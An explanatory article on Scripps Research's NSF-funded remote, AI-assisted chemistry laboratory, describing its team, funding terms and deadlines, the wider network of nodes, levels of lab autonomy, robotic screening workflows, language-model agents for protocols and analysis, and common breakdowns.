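# The $19.5 million award to Scripps Research for an open-access autonomous chemistry laboratory

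## The award, the team and the federal programme

The Chemistry Node is a laboratory at Scripps Research, a nonprofit biomedical research institute in La Jolla, California, that chemists elsewhere will be able to program and use over the internet. On 26 August 2026 Scripps Research announced a four-year, $19.5 million award to set it up. The money comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research across science and engineering. Scripps Research already has robots, measuring instruments and staff for this kind of work in its Automated Synthesis Facility, and the award pays to extend them. Its partners on the project are the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Sunthetics, a company that applies AI to chemistry. The node is one of 20 laboratories in a new national network.

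UCLA's *Abigail Doyle and collaborators awarded $19.5 million* (2026) reprints the partners' announcement. They describe an autonomous, open-access laboratory that will turn a researcher's idea into experiments, run them on robots, analyse the results in real time and then use AI to propose the next set. They also call it a "discovery engine". The laboratory has published no results so far, so the firmest facts about it are who runs it, what NSF will pay for and which deadlines come with the money.

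### The team

Brandon Orzolek leads the project as principal investigator and is responsible to NSF for the award. Orzolek is also scientific director of the Automated Synthesis Facility, the laboratory that the award funds.

Three co-principal investigators lead the rest of the work. Keary Engle, a professor at Scripps Research and dean of its graduate and postdoctoral studies, leads the design of the catalytic experiments, and members of Engle's research group will be among the first to try the system. Abigail Doyle, a chemistry professor at UCLA, directs "data-rich" experimental design (planning each experiment to give as much usable data as possible), quality control and the integration of software from academic groups. According to UCLA, Doyle will also lead the search for new catalytic reactions with automation and open-source AI tools. Daniela Blanco, chief executive of Sunthetics,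 leads the work to integrate AI and develop the web interface through which users will access the laboratory.

Sunthetics, a company, is responsible for the part of the project that outside chemists will see first. Doyle's tools are open-source, but the announcement does not specify whether Sunthetics's software will be.

The partnership also follows from NSF's rules. Each proposal needed at least one co-principal investigator with expertise in data management and AI. When several institutions applied together, one had to submit the proposal and pay the others through subawards, according to a webinar for applicants (Baru and Vadati, 2025, *NSF PCL Test Bed*). Scripps Research therefore receives the $19.5 million and passes on shares to UCLA and Sunthetics. It has not announced the size of those shares.

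### What a synthetic chemist does

A synthetic chemist makes molecules, usually by joining or altering simpler ones bought from a supplier. The product may be a candidate medicine, a pesticide or a building block for a new material.

Ethyl acetate, the solvent in many nail-polish removers, makes a small example. A chemist mixes acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, with ethanol, which is ordinary alcohol. One molecule of each combines to give one molecule of ethyl acetate and one of water:

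acetic acid + ethanol ⇌ ethyl acetate + water

At room temperature the mixture reacts very slowly. A little sulfuric acid speeds up the reaction by donating a hydrogen ion to the acetic acid, which makes it easier for ethanol to attach. The mixture regains the ion once the ethyl acetate has formed. Because sulfuric acid is a *catalyst*, a substance that speeds up a reaction and is regenerated by it, a small amount can help convert many molecules.

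The double arrow means that the reaction also runs backwards, with ethyl acetate and water turning back into the starting materials, which limits how much product the chemist gets. Sixty grams of acetic acid and 46 grams of ethanol contain equal numbers of molecules, and together they could give at most 88 grams of ethyl acetate. The two directions balance when the amount of ethyl acetate times the amount of water is about four times the amount of acetic acid times the amount of ethanol, counting in molecules. If x is the fraction of acetic acid that has reacted, then x² / (1 − x)² = 4, and x is two-thirds. The chemist gets about 59 grams out of a possible 88, or 67%, and this percentage is called the *yield*.

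The chemist can raise the yield to about 90% by using three molecules of ethanol for every one of acetic acid, which changes the equation to x² / [(1 − x)(3 − x)] = 4. More catalyst would not have raised the yield, because a catalyst speeds up the reaction without changing the final balance. Heat also speeds up the reaction. The *reaction conditions* are everything the chemist can set: the proportions, the catalyst, the temperature, the concentration, the time and the solvent (the liquid in which the reaction takes place, if there is one).

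Chemists worked out good conditions for making ethyl acetate long ago, but nobody knows good conditions for a newly invented reaction, and often no simple equation predicts them. Five catalysts, ten solvents, four temperatures and three concentrations make 600 combinations, and a good solvent for one catalyst may be bad for another. Chemists have traditionally tested a small share of such combinations by hand, choosing each trial from experience. In the announcement, Engle describes this as working "manually, vial by vial".

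The Chemistry Node's first targets include reactions that use several catalysts' cycles at once to make small organic molecules, carbon-based compounds of the kind found in most medicines. Each cycle has to supply its product to the next at a suitable rate, and the announcement compares the cycles to interlocking gears. These reactions are harder to tune because a temperature that suits one cycle may leave another with too little or too much material, so the chemist can't adjust the cycles one at a time.

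Scripps's plan is close to one of the three examples NSF gave applicants to the programme, which was high-throughput experimentation for finding catalysts. This means running many small reactions in parallel. The agency observed that relatively few laboratories have the equipment, and fewer still have large catalyst collections or the special instruments for reactions driven by light, electricity or pressure.

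### What NSF means by a programmable cloud laboratory

NSF invited proposals and set out its terms in *Test Bed* (2025), solicitation number 25-541, which it posted on 16 July 2025. The programme's full name is "Test Bed: Toward a Network of Programmable Cloud Laboratories" (PCL Test Bed), and NSF calls each laboratory in it a node.

NSF uses the term "programmable cloud laboratory" for a laboratory that can run automated workflows, with AI helping at each stage from designing an experiment to interpreting its data. A workflow is the ordered list of steps in an experiment, such as dispensing liquids, heating them for two hours, taking a sample and measuring it. Users can log in remotely and run workflows they have specified and programmed themselves. The word "cloud" comes from cloud computing, in which customers rent time on remote computers.

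NSF expects every node to give remote access to its instruments through open, standardised interfaces, meaning published sets of commands by which a user's software can operate the equipment. Each node must also let users specify and run their own experiments, follow the standards for data, measurement and AI models that the nodes develop together, and provide staff who can help. Letting users specify their own experiments distinguishes a programmable laboratory from the service laboratories that many universities already run, where scientists send in samples and choose from a menu of standard tests.

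Remote users will still depend on staff at the laboratory. NSF expects the laboratory to provide people who can respond during an experiment as quickly as it requires, and who can help afterwards with publishing data or redesigning the work.

NSF encourages nodes to include at least some self-driving workflows in the first two years, but does not require them. It uses "self-driving" for experiments in which an automated system uses AI to design, run and analyse the work. Each node must offer users tools to analyse their data and to apply AI in choosing the next step, but a node could meet these terms even if a chemist picked every experiment. The autonomy described in Scripps's announcement is largely the team's own ambition and goes beyond what NSF asked for.

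### What the money can buy, and how it arrives

Only organisations with an existing shared instrument facility, or a laboratory of similar capability, could apply. NSF ruled out laboratories built from scratch, and said it would return without review any proposal that asked for money for buildings, utilities or related costs. It allowed new instruments "in limited circumstances", if applicants could justify them scientifically and made them fully available to the programme. Existing instruments may be shared between the node and other work.

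These rules explain why the award goes to a facility that already has robots, including its core machine, a vial-handling system made by Unchained Labs. The permitted costs are mostly running costs: operators, maintenance, chemicals and other supplies, connecting existing instruments to the network, computing, and technical staff to support users. Applicants could also include the salaries of scientists who test the node while pursuing its research goals. Scripps Research has published no budget, so it is unknown how much of the $19.5 million the Chemistry Node will spend on people and how much on new machines.

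NSF capped funding for each node at $5 million a year for four years. Scripps's award averages $4.875 million a year.

The award is a cooperative agreement, a type of federal funding in which the agency stays involved in the work. NSF plans to provide the full $19.5 million in yearly instalments. Each instalment depends on whether the agency has the funds and on the team's progress against measures that the team and NSF set. The principal investigator must also file a report at least 90 days before each budget period ends, and a missing report delays the next instalment.

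Scripps Research's announcement does not include the award number, the start date or the amount NSF has committed so far. The programme's page, NSF's *Test Bed*, links to a list of the awards, and NSF's record for each award should include the amount committed to date.

The condition about available funds matters because the White House has proposed deep cuts to NSF. In *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), FABBS, a federation of societies in the behavioural and brain sciences, describes the request for the 2027 fiscal year, which the administration released on 3 April 2026. FABBS points out that Congress decides the final sums and largely rejected similar cuts for 2026. Hujber, writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows federal technology policy, reports a budget request that would cut NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and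 Partnerships, which is in charge of the PCL Test Bed, by 43.4%. The same request includes $50 million for a "Test Beds" programme.

NSF has committed $380 million to the 20 nodes over four years, or $95 million a year if it spreads the payments evenly. A $50 million budget line would cover just over half of that. The comparison is rough because the nodes may draw on other budget lines and NSF may pay more in some years than in others. Given Congress's record, I would guess that a cut on the proposed scale is unlikely, though a smaller or later instalment in one of the four years seems plausible.

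### The deadlines

NSF required every applicant to commit to a timeline with at least the stages below. The last column assumes that Scripps's award began in August 2026, the month of the announcement.

| Stage | NSF's deadline | What the node must have ready | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha release | 1 year after the start | A first version for users, with work centred on instruments, software and workflows at the node's own site | August 2027 |
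| Beta | 1.5 years | Complete workflows, from beginning to end, for the node's chosen research problems | February 2028 |
| Robust user service | 2 years | Support for new "friendly" users from outside the original project | August 2028 |
| Test Bed 2.0 | Years 3 and 4 | Training materials and staff time for first-time users, including those from institutions with few resources | August 2028 to August 2030 |
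| Project end | 4 years | A plan for running the node after the award | August 2030 |

The table doesn't give the detailed criteria for each stage, which the funded teams were to settle with NSF staff at their first meeting. Until those criteria are public, an outsider can't tell how good an alpha release has to be.

None of NSF's stages requires a closed loop, but Orzolek expects the node to work as one by year four, so that a chemist in any country could submit an idea and get a finished product. In a closed loop, software proposes experiments, machines run and measure them, and the software uses the results to propose the next ones.

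NSF's schedule is more demanding than Scripps's on access, because outsiders should be using the node after two years, whether or not the loop is closed. Scripps has promised more automation than NSF asked for. The beta stage comes closest to Orzolek's goal, because it also requires a run from start to finish. But at that stage the team runs problems it chose itself, with chemistry it knows. An outside user's idea may need a reagent the laboratory doesn't stock, or a measurement its software can't interpret. Scripps has given itself about two years, between beta and the fourth year, to deal with such cases.

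Outsiders can also use the schedule to check progress well before 2030. If the award began in August 2026, a node with no outside users by the end of 2028 would be behind NSF's timetable. Outsiders could see this without judging how autonomous the machines were.

### From six nodes to twenty

The network is much larger than NSF first planned. In its July 2025 solicitation, the agency expected to make four to six awards totalling $100 million. When NSF announced the funding opportunity, it said that the money depended on future appropriations and that the initial focus would be biotechnology and materials science. On 22 July 2026, NSF announced $380 million for 20 teams in fields from biology and chemistry to metals and electronics.

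Nearly all of the growth comes from adding nodes. Five awards at the maximum of $20 million would have used up the original budget, and the average award is now $19 million. The larger network probably helped a chemistry laboratory such as Scripps's, since a programme of six nodes that focused first on other fields would have had less room for one.

NSF gave no reason for the increase when it announced the awards, but its description of the programme's purpose changed. In 2025 the agency linked the laboratories to the White House's AI Action Plan and to a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. In 2026 it also called them a core contribution to the Genesis Mission, the US government's effort to use AI for scientific discovery, whose challenges include autonomous laboratories. Either a higher political priority or a large number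 of strong proposals could explain the bigger budget.

The network's headline figure of $400 million includes money from the Astera Institute, a philanthropy that funds science and technology. NSF put Astera's contribution at "upwards of $20 million", while Moss (2026), in *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science*, put it at "up to $20 million". Moss is Astera's science policy lead, and the donor's own statement of its limit seems safer to use. Both organisations speak of matching, but $20 million is only about a twentieth of NSF's share. Astera intends the money mainly for common data standards and faster sharing of results.

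### The other nodes

Most of the other nodes work on materials or biology. The University of California, Santa Barbara has $20 million for polymers and other soft materials (UCSB, 2026). A second polymer project, PoLARIS, will use five laboratories at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory (Dailing, *Remotely operated, robotic lab receives $20 million National Science Foundation grant*). Virginia Tech will open its semiconductor facilities to remote users (Virginia Tech, 2026), and Rice University's *Accelerating discovery* reports $19.9 million for electronic and quantum materials. The SCI Institute at the University of Utah describes robots that stack sheets of material about one atom thick to make quantum devices. Penn State received $20 million for a collaboration of 21 partners led by materials scientist Joan Redwing.

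On the biological side, Boston University has $20 million to extend a laboratory it opened in 2018, which processed 6,000 COVID tests a day during the pandemic (Boston University, 2026). The AAU, an association of research universities, reports that Northwestern University will use the same sum to design, build and test proteins. Stanford University's *Researchers awarded grant for AI-guided research facilities* (2026) describes a $20 million project led by Mark Musen, a professor of computational medicine. Carnegie Mellon University's existing AI Science Foundry will get "up to" $20 million, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*.

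The best evidence that the $19.5 million includes none of Astera's money is Scripps's announcement, which attributes all of it to NSF and doesn't mention Astera. The totals are consistent with this but don't prove it. Ten of the nodes, including Scripps and NC State, report awards that add up to about $199 million. If NSF is paying all of that, it would have about $181 million left for the other ten, or $18 million each, which is quite possible. Some universities may also have counted a share of Astera's contribution. Stanford, for example, describes its $20 million as part of the $400 million total. Neither NSF nor Astera broke the total down by node when they announced the partnership.

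The nodes start from different positions. UCSB builds on a national facility with more than 300 users and $43.5 million in NSF investment over a decade. Javier Read de Alaniz, who leads the UCSB node, defines success after four years as a national community of researchers who log in, run real experiments and get standardised data back. This definition measures use and is a simpler test than Orzolek's closed loop.

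The closest counterpart to the Scripps laboratory is SPEED, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University for solution-phase chemistry (reactions between substances dissolved in a liquid) and materials science. The university has a four-year, $20 million award for the project. SPEED's first three research areas are catalysts for chemical manufacturing, semiconductor materials, and photocatalysts, which use light to drive a reaction. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology contributes machine learning for chemistry, and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill contributes expertise in catalysis.

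Milad Abolhasani, who leads SPEED, had already built several self-driving laboratories at NC State. Scripps contributes a facility that supports synthetic chemists, along with Engle's and Doyle's experience of the reactions. Abolhasani expects SPEED to shorten the discovery of materials and molecules from years to weeks. Orzolek also speaks of speeding up science that would otherwise take years. Neither has yet published a comparison from the new nodes to support such a speedup.

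NSF requires nodes that work in the same general area to collaborate, and both of these nodes begin with catalysts. The agency left the details of the collaboration until after it had chosen the teams. One useful collaboration would be to run the same catalytic reaction in La Jolla and Raleigh, from the same written workflow, and compare the yields.

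## Automated and autonomous: what the machines do and what people still do

A robot can repeat a reaction from a written workflow, but a person usually decides what goes into the workflow. A laboratory is *automated* if machines carry out steps that a person has fixed in advance. It is *autonomous* if it can choose the next experiment itself, based on earlier results. Scripps Research calls the Chemistry Node both "fully automated" and "autonomous", but a laboratory can be one without being the other.

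A robot that fills 96 vials from a chemist's list is automated but not autonomous. If every reaction fails, it will set up the same 96 again unless the chemist changes the list. A machine can also choose the experiments while people carry them out. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, describe a 2022 project in which a statistical model chose reactions from 924 possible combinations of starting materials, catalysts, solvents, bases and temperatures. People dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and analysed the products. The project still found conditions that gave much better yields than a widely used earlier recipe.

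### Levels of autonomy

Tobias and Wahab include a published scale that scores a laboratory's hardware and software separately.

| Score | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the experiment by hand | People choose every experiment |
| 1 | Machines do single tasks | Software chooses one round of experiments |
| 2 | Machines do several tasks in a row, as a workflow | Software chooses over many rounds, within limits that people set |
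| 3 | Machines do everything except restocking, resetting and maintenance | Software also sets the limits |

The two scores combine into an overall level from 0 to 5. Level 4 requires at least 2 on each, and level 5 requires 3 on both.

Scripps's facility was in the lower half of this scale before the award. Orzolek and Jason Chen, who directs Scripps's shared facilities, wrote an abstract for an April 2025 open house at Unchained Labs, the company that makes the facility's robots. They described plans to harmonise "fully- to semi-automated workflows" (Unchained Labs, 2025), which fits a hardware score of 1 or 2. They mentioned no software that picked experiments, so the software score was probably 0 and the overall level no higher than 2.

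The closed loop that Orzolek expects by year four would reach level 4, because software would choose reactions over many rounds. The hardware is already close to the score required for that level, so most of the remaining progress has to come from software.

The same laboratory can have different levels of autonomy on different scales. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials from powders. Tobias and Wahab put it at level 4 of 5, as does *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026). *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at level 5. Ron Alterovitz, co-author of another five-level scale, thought in early 2025 that most laboratories were at level 1 or 2 and that none had reached level 4, according to SCI, a society for the chemical industry. If Scripps announces a level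 for its node, readers will need to know which scale it used.

A more practical test is whether a person has to approve each run. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review, counts a laboratory as less autonomous if someone must approve every routine experiment beforehand, but not if someone only watches and can press an emergency stop. By this standard, a node whose staff approved every plate would fall short of Orzolek's goal even if software had proposed every reaction.

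Scripps may have good reasons to keep such approvals. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* treats full autonomy as an unacceptable risk at national facilities with many outside users, because failures are expensive and the users' experiments vary so much. Expense is less of a concern for chemistry in small vials, where a failed reaction wastes a few milligrams of material, but variety is just as much of a concern, since the node will run reactions that its staff have never tried.

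### One screen, from request to result

Suppose a chemist at a small college wants to join two molecules and doesn't know which catalyst will work. The chemist asks to test each of 12 catalysts with each of eight additives, in one solvent and at one temperature. That makes 96 combinations, one for each vial in a plate. Scripps already runs this kind of screen on its core machine, the Big Kahuna.

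The first job is to translate the request into instructions for the robot that specify what goes into each vial, how much, in what order, and when to heat, stir and stop. A chemist's description usually leaves some of this out, such as whether to add the solids before the liquids or when to cap a vial so that the solvent doesn't evaporate. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that also has a Big Kahuna, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks settling such details, according to its *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). Writing the instructions requires both the scientist's knowledge of the chemistry and the engineer's knowledge of the machine.

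Someone also has to work out the quantities. A small reaction might use 10 micromoles of starting material (a micromole is a millionth of a mole, which is a fixed, very large number of molecules). If the amount of catalyst is 5% of that and a mole of it weighs 500 grams, each vial needs 0.25 milligrams, about as much as a few grains of salt. Weighing this 96 times would be slow and inaccurate. It is easier to dissolve 2.5 milligrams of each catalyst in a millilitre of solvent and put a tenth of a millilitre into each of eight vials, which reduces the 96 weighings to 12, one for each catalyst. Software can do these calculations once it has the recipe.

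Next, people stock the robot. *Thinking outside the library* (Le Vaillant, Gromat and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage at Iktos, a French company that designs drugs with AI and uses a robot from another maker. Chemists spent about two hours checking the plan for 135 reactions, or roughly a minute each. They then put the starting materials into barcoded vials, prepared stock solutions and loaded everything onto the machine. The robot scanned the barcodes to find each chemical, so the chemists could put the vials in any position. At the Chemistry Node, Scripps's staff will have to do all of this for remote users.

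The robot can then fill the vials. Each vial gets two starting materials, a catalyst and an additive, so the plate needs 384 doses. Unchained Labs' *Big Kahuna Process Chemistry Brochure* (2021) shows a gripper that moves vials and plates, a balance with a camera, separate tools for dispensing solids and liquids, and a station that caps and uncaps vials. Customers choose most of these parts, so Scripps's machine may differ. Many catalysts stop working when exposed to oxygen or moisture, so the robot can handle them inside a sealed box filled with an unreactive gas such as nitrogen.

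Heating and stirring need the least human help. The robot puts the plate on a station that holds it at the chosen temperature and stirs the vials with magnets or shakes them. All 96 vials on a plate normally share a temperature, but the machine can run several plates at once at different temperatures, according to Unchained Labs' *Reaction screening*. Testing four temperatures would therefore require four plates, or 384 reactions.

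When the time is up, the robot draws a little liquid from each vial, dilutes it and puts it into a fresh container for analysis. In some automated laboratories, a person then carries the samples to the next machine. *Towards a modular architecture for science factories* (Vescovi, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2023) calls this "human automation" and gives Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial remote laboratory, as an example. The announcement does not specify whether a person or a machine will carry samples at Scripps. If a person does, a plate that finishes at midnight may not be moved until morning, which would delay the software that needs its results.

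The usual analysis is liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry (LC-MS). A pump pushes the sample through a narrow tube packed with fine particles. Compounds that cling to the particles come out later than those that don't, so the mixture separates. A detector measures how much ultraviolet light each compound absorbs as it leaves the tube and records this as a peak on a chart. The mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge and measures their mass relative to that charge.

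Analysis can take longer than the reactions. A University of Toronto team assumed 15 minutes per sample in simulations of its own instrument, and at that rate a plate of 96 samples would take 24 hours. Faster methods leave less time to separate similar compounds. The machines can work through a queue unattended, and one instrument in the University of Pennsylvania's *hte center* holds up to 15 plates.

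Finally, a person or a program has to interpret the peaks. The user knows the mass of the desired product, so software can search all 96 charts for it and measure the area of the matching peak. A larger peak usually means more product, but its area doesn't give the yield directly, because different compounds absorb different amounts of light. Chemists calibrate the signal with a known amount of the pure product, which isn't available if the molecule is new.

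Results from Iktos show how misleading a peak can be. Le Vaillant and colleagues sent 12 products to an outside company for purification. Two of them had accounted for 100% of the ultraviolet signal, yet the company recovered none of one and only 10% of the other. The samples were away for about three weeks, so the products may have decomposed, or the purification may have gone wrong. A peak can also come from the wrong molecule, because different arrangements of the same atoms have the same mass.

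### Reactions under pressure

Reactions that need a gas under pressure don't suit plates of open or capped vials, so for these Scripps has the Junior, another Unchained Labs robot, fitted with an Optimization Sampling Reactor (OSR). The OSR has eight chambers whose temperature and pressure can be set separately. According to Unchained Labs' *Reaction optimization*, it works from −15 to 200 °C and at up to 27.6 bar, about 27 times atmospheric pressure.

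Orzolek and Chen listed three kinds of reaction that Scripps already runs in its OSR. Hydrogenations add hydrogen to a molecule, often across a double bond between two carbon atoms. Carbonylations insert carbon monoxide, adding a carbon–oxygen group of the kind found in many medicines. Aerobic oxidations use oxygen, usually from air, in place of a harsher chemical. Orzolek and Chen called Scripps's OSR one of the busiest in the world and said their facility had helped Unchained Labs develop inserts for smaller reactions.

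The robot prepares the reactions in glass vials and places them in the chambers. Software admits a measured amount of gas and tracks how much each reaction consumes, which gives a running estimate of its progress. For example, a millimole of a molecule with one double bond should take up a millimole of hydrogen, or about 24 millilitres at room temperature and normal pressure. When the reaction has consumed 12 millilitres, it is about half finished, provided that nothing leaks and no side reaction uses hydrogen.

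The OSR's main advantage is that it can take samples without releasing the pressure. A needle enters through a small antechamber, which works like an airlock, and draws out some liquid while the reaction continues. Releasing the pressure often deactivates the catalyst, according to a 2018 Scripps application to the National Institutes of Health, summarised on the grants database Grantome. Without such a device, chemists therefore often have to set up a separate reaction for each time point they want to measure. Following eight sets of conditions at six time points would take them 48 reactions, compared with eight in the OSR.

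People still connect the gas supplies, stock the robot and decide which conditions to compare. The OSR runs at most eight reactions at a time, far fewer than a plate, so a user might screen catalysts on the Big Kahuna and study only the best few under pressure. Some reactions give no product without the gas, however, and even the first screen of those would have to run eight at a time unless Scripps had a different reactor. Unchained Labs sells one that runs up to 96 pressurised reactions, according to its *Workflow Guide Big Kahuna for Process chemistry* (2021).

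### Agents that write protocols and read results

Scripps plans to automate translating the request and interpreting the results, the two stages of the screen that depend most on expert judgement. The announcement that UCLA reprints uses the word "agentically" for the analysis. This implies an agent, a language model that plans and takes steps by calling software tools or instruments.

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, programmers give it a list of tools, each with a description and its required inputs. One tool might convert milligrams of a liquid into microlitres, and another might add a sample to the LC-MS queue. When the model's output names a tool and supplies the inputs, an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model might then call another tool, ask the user a question or finish. For reading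 data, the tools are conventional software that finds the peaks and measures their areas. The model uses those numbers to judge whether the product is present and whether the sample looks faulty.

A well-known early example in chemistry is Coscientist, which Gabe Gomes's group at Carnegie Mellon University built around the language model GPT-4 in 2023. Stoughton reports in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* that it looked up a family of Nobel Prize-winning reactions, designed a procedure within minutes and made the products on the first try. People still moved the plates between machines. Gomes told Scientific American that the idea came from his worry that chemists wouldn't bother to use Carnegie Mellon's planned cloud laboratory, which would have $50 million of equipment but require users to control it through code. Scripps faces the same problem with its remote users.

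*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a translating agent already built at PNNL for the Big Kahuna. A user types a description of the experiment, and a supervising agent passes parts of the job to five others. One asks the user about anything unclear, one calculates quantities, one arranges the vials, one adds steps such as heating and stirring, and one puts everything in order. A further agent checks the result, up to five times in one version. The team left the last stage, writing the file that drives the robot, to conventional code. Language models sometimes make mistakes in such files, while fixed rules could produce them without error.

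The PNNL team tested AutoLabs on five experiments, from eight simple mixtures to reactions with timed transfers between two plates. Two of the five included the reaction that makes ethyl acetate. The researchers wrote out the correct procedures themselves and compared them with the agent's. On the difficult experiments the best versions had an F1 score above 0.89. This score combines P, the share of the agent's steps that were correct, with R, the share of the necessary steps that the agent included:

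F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an experiment needs 20 steps and the agent writes 20 but gets only 18 right, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. The two wrong steps might be harmless or might ruin the whole plate. PNNL said in a news release that AutoLabs translated all five experiments successfully, which seems generous given these scores. An engineer would still want to read the procedure before the robot ran it.

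AutoLabs used GPT-4o and o3-mini, both now old models. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, which is better at reasoning, improved the results more than any other change and cut errors in chemical quantities by over 85% in complex tasks. Current models would therefore probably do better still. Since PNNL has released the code and Scripps has the same robot, Scripps could start from AutoLabs, although it hasn't announced plans to.

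The closest published example of agentic analysis comes from Toronto. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent based on Claude Opus 5 to an LC-MS instrument and asked it to find the best way to make an orange dye. People prepared a plate with 28 wells, most of which tested six oxidising mixtures at four strengths each. The agent chose the measurement order, queued the samples and interpreted the results as they arrived.

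The agent obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. It made 465 tool calls, and software refused or deferred 12 of them, for instance because another session was using the instrument or a well was already in the queue. In the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, which lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

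The agent also interpreted the results correctly. It identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant, and its ranking matched one from a conventional script. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the dye, and a pure sample of the compound confirmed it. The task required some judgement, because mixtures containing bleach used up nearly all the starting material but made far less of the dye, so choosing conditions only by how much starting material disappeared would have given the wrong answer.

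The Toronto result makes Scripps's plan for agentic analysis look realistic, but the work covered one reaction on one plate, with each condition tested in a single well. The researchers also approved the agent's limits beforehand and later told it to measure every well. The agent read the results of reactions that people had already prepared, which is a separate task from choosing which reactions to run next.

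In the largest of the recent experiments, a model also proposed the chemistry. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, an AI system and automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one, to improve a reaction that joins carbon and nitrogen atoms. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand on a larger scale, the new conditions gave a higher yield in 11.

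People wrote the prompts, chose four research proposals from those that the system had ranked highest, corrected some of the experimental plans, and helped prepare the chemicals. OpenAI therefore calls the work "near-autonomous". The largest correction ruled out a solvent that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. The process took three months, from the first prompt to sharing the results with outside experts. That included the time people spent choosing proposals and correcting plans, which faster robots wouldn't shorten.

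Success rates are lower when the task is to make many different molecules. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an agent-run laboratory at the company onepot.ai that makes tens of compounds a day for research and commercial use. It offered seven types of reaction, with average success rates from 50% to 88% depending on the type. The Chemistry Node will probably have to start with similarly few types.

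Agents also make mistakes that no chemist would. When OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design biology experiments, it included so many ingredients in one mixture that it set the volume of water below zero. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the laboratory's technicians noticed the error. A one-line software check would catch it, but a wrong volume that is physically possible is harder to catch because the robot will dispense it.

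### Breakdowns and repairs

The A-Lab runs through the night. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop the whole sequence. When the robots can't reset themselves, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message in the middle of the night, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

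Such faults are common enough to affect a facility that runs plates every day. Vescovi and colleagues cite error rates of one in 50 to one in 500 samples in automated materials experiments. If errors are independent and occur at the same rates in chemistry, the chance that a plate of 96 samples has none is 14% at the higher rate ((1 − 1/50)⁹⁶) and 83% at the lower ((1 − 1/500)⁹⁶). A laboratory that ran one plate a day would therefore have a faulty plate on most days at the higher rate and about once every six days at the lower.

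Many of these faults would ruin only one result. A halt during dispensing can ruin more, because the first vials may already be reacting while the last are still empty. If the robot resumes three hours later, the results from that plate are no longer directly comparable, and someone has to decide whether to keep them.

Wu and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether people could make physical repairs remotely. They staged three faults: a robot that stopped while moving a vial, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Volunteers watched through a camera on a robot arm and steered the arm with a 3D mouse. The dropped vial was the hardest to fix because the operator had to tilt the arm as well as move it in every direction. Volunteers tended to finish sooner when separate keys controlled some of the tilting. The study was small, and Scripps would need a suitable arm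 within reach of its equipment. Still, remote repair could save staff a drive to La Jolla at night.

Some breakdowns occur in the data and need no physical repair. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) covers 203 measurements of light passing through thin films. The standard analysis failed on 20 of them. An agent adjusted the settings within fixed limits, recovered 16 and left the other four blank because it could find no reliable value. Leaving those four blank was as valuable as recovering the rest, because software that always returned a number would pass bad results into the next round of experiments.

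Failed reactions can be harder to spot than a jammed rack, because the robot finishes its work normally. At Iktos, 86 of the 135 reactions gave the expected product, or 64%. All 14 reductive aminations had failed. The chemists knew that this reaction usually worked 65% to 80% of the time on their robot, so they suspected the procedure. They repeated the 14 with a different solvent and a larger amount of one reagent, taken from a new batch. This time 11 worked, which raised the overall success rate to 72%. Because the chemists changed all three at once, they couldn't tell which had caused the failure. A remote user without their experience of the robot might have seen 14 failures and given up on the reaction.

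## Closed-loop optimisation: how software chooses the next reaction

A plate of 96 vials can test only a small fraction of the possible conditions for a reaction. Many catalysts consist of a metal and a *ligand*, a molecule that attaches to the metal and alters how it reacts. The mixture often also needs a base to remove hydrogen ions. Ten ligands, eight metal sources, six bases, six solvents and four temperatures make 11,520 combinations, enough to fill 120 plates. At 15 minutes per sample, one LC-MS instrument would take 120 days to analyse them.

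A *full screen* runs every combination, so it will find the best one, measurement errors aside, but few laboratories have the resources for one this large. Chemists more often change one variable at a time. They start from a plausible combination, try the other nine ligands, keep the best, try the other seven metal sources, and so on. That takes only 30 experiments, but it can miss options that work well only together. Suppose ligand A gives a 50% yield in toluene and 40% in ethanol, while ligand B gives 30% in toluene and 90% in ethanol. A chemist who starts in toluene will keep ligand A, find that ethanol lowers its yield, and stop at 50%.

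*Design of experiments*, a statistical method, can avoid this trap. The chemist chooses a set of experiments in advance, spread out so that a fitted equation can estimate how the variables act together as well as separately. The equation then predicts the best combination. This works well for quantities such as temperature, but ligands and solvents have no natural order. Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as A Tool for Chemical Synthesis*, found that listing the same options in a different order could change which experiments a design included and how high a yield it reached.

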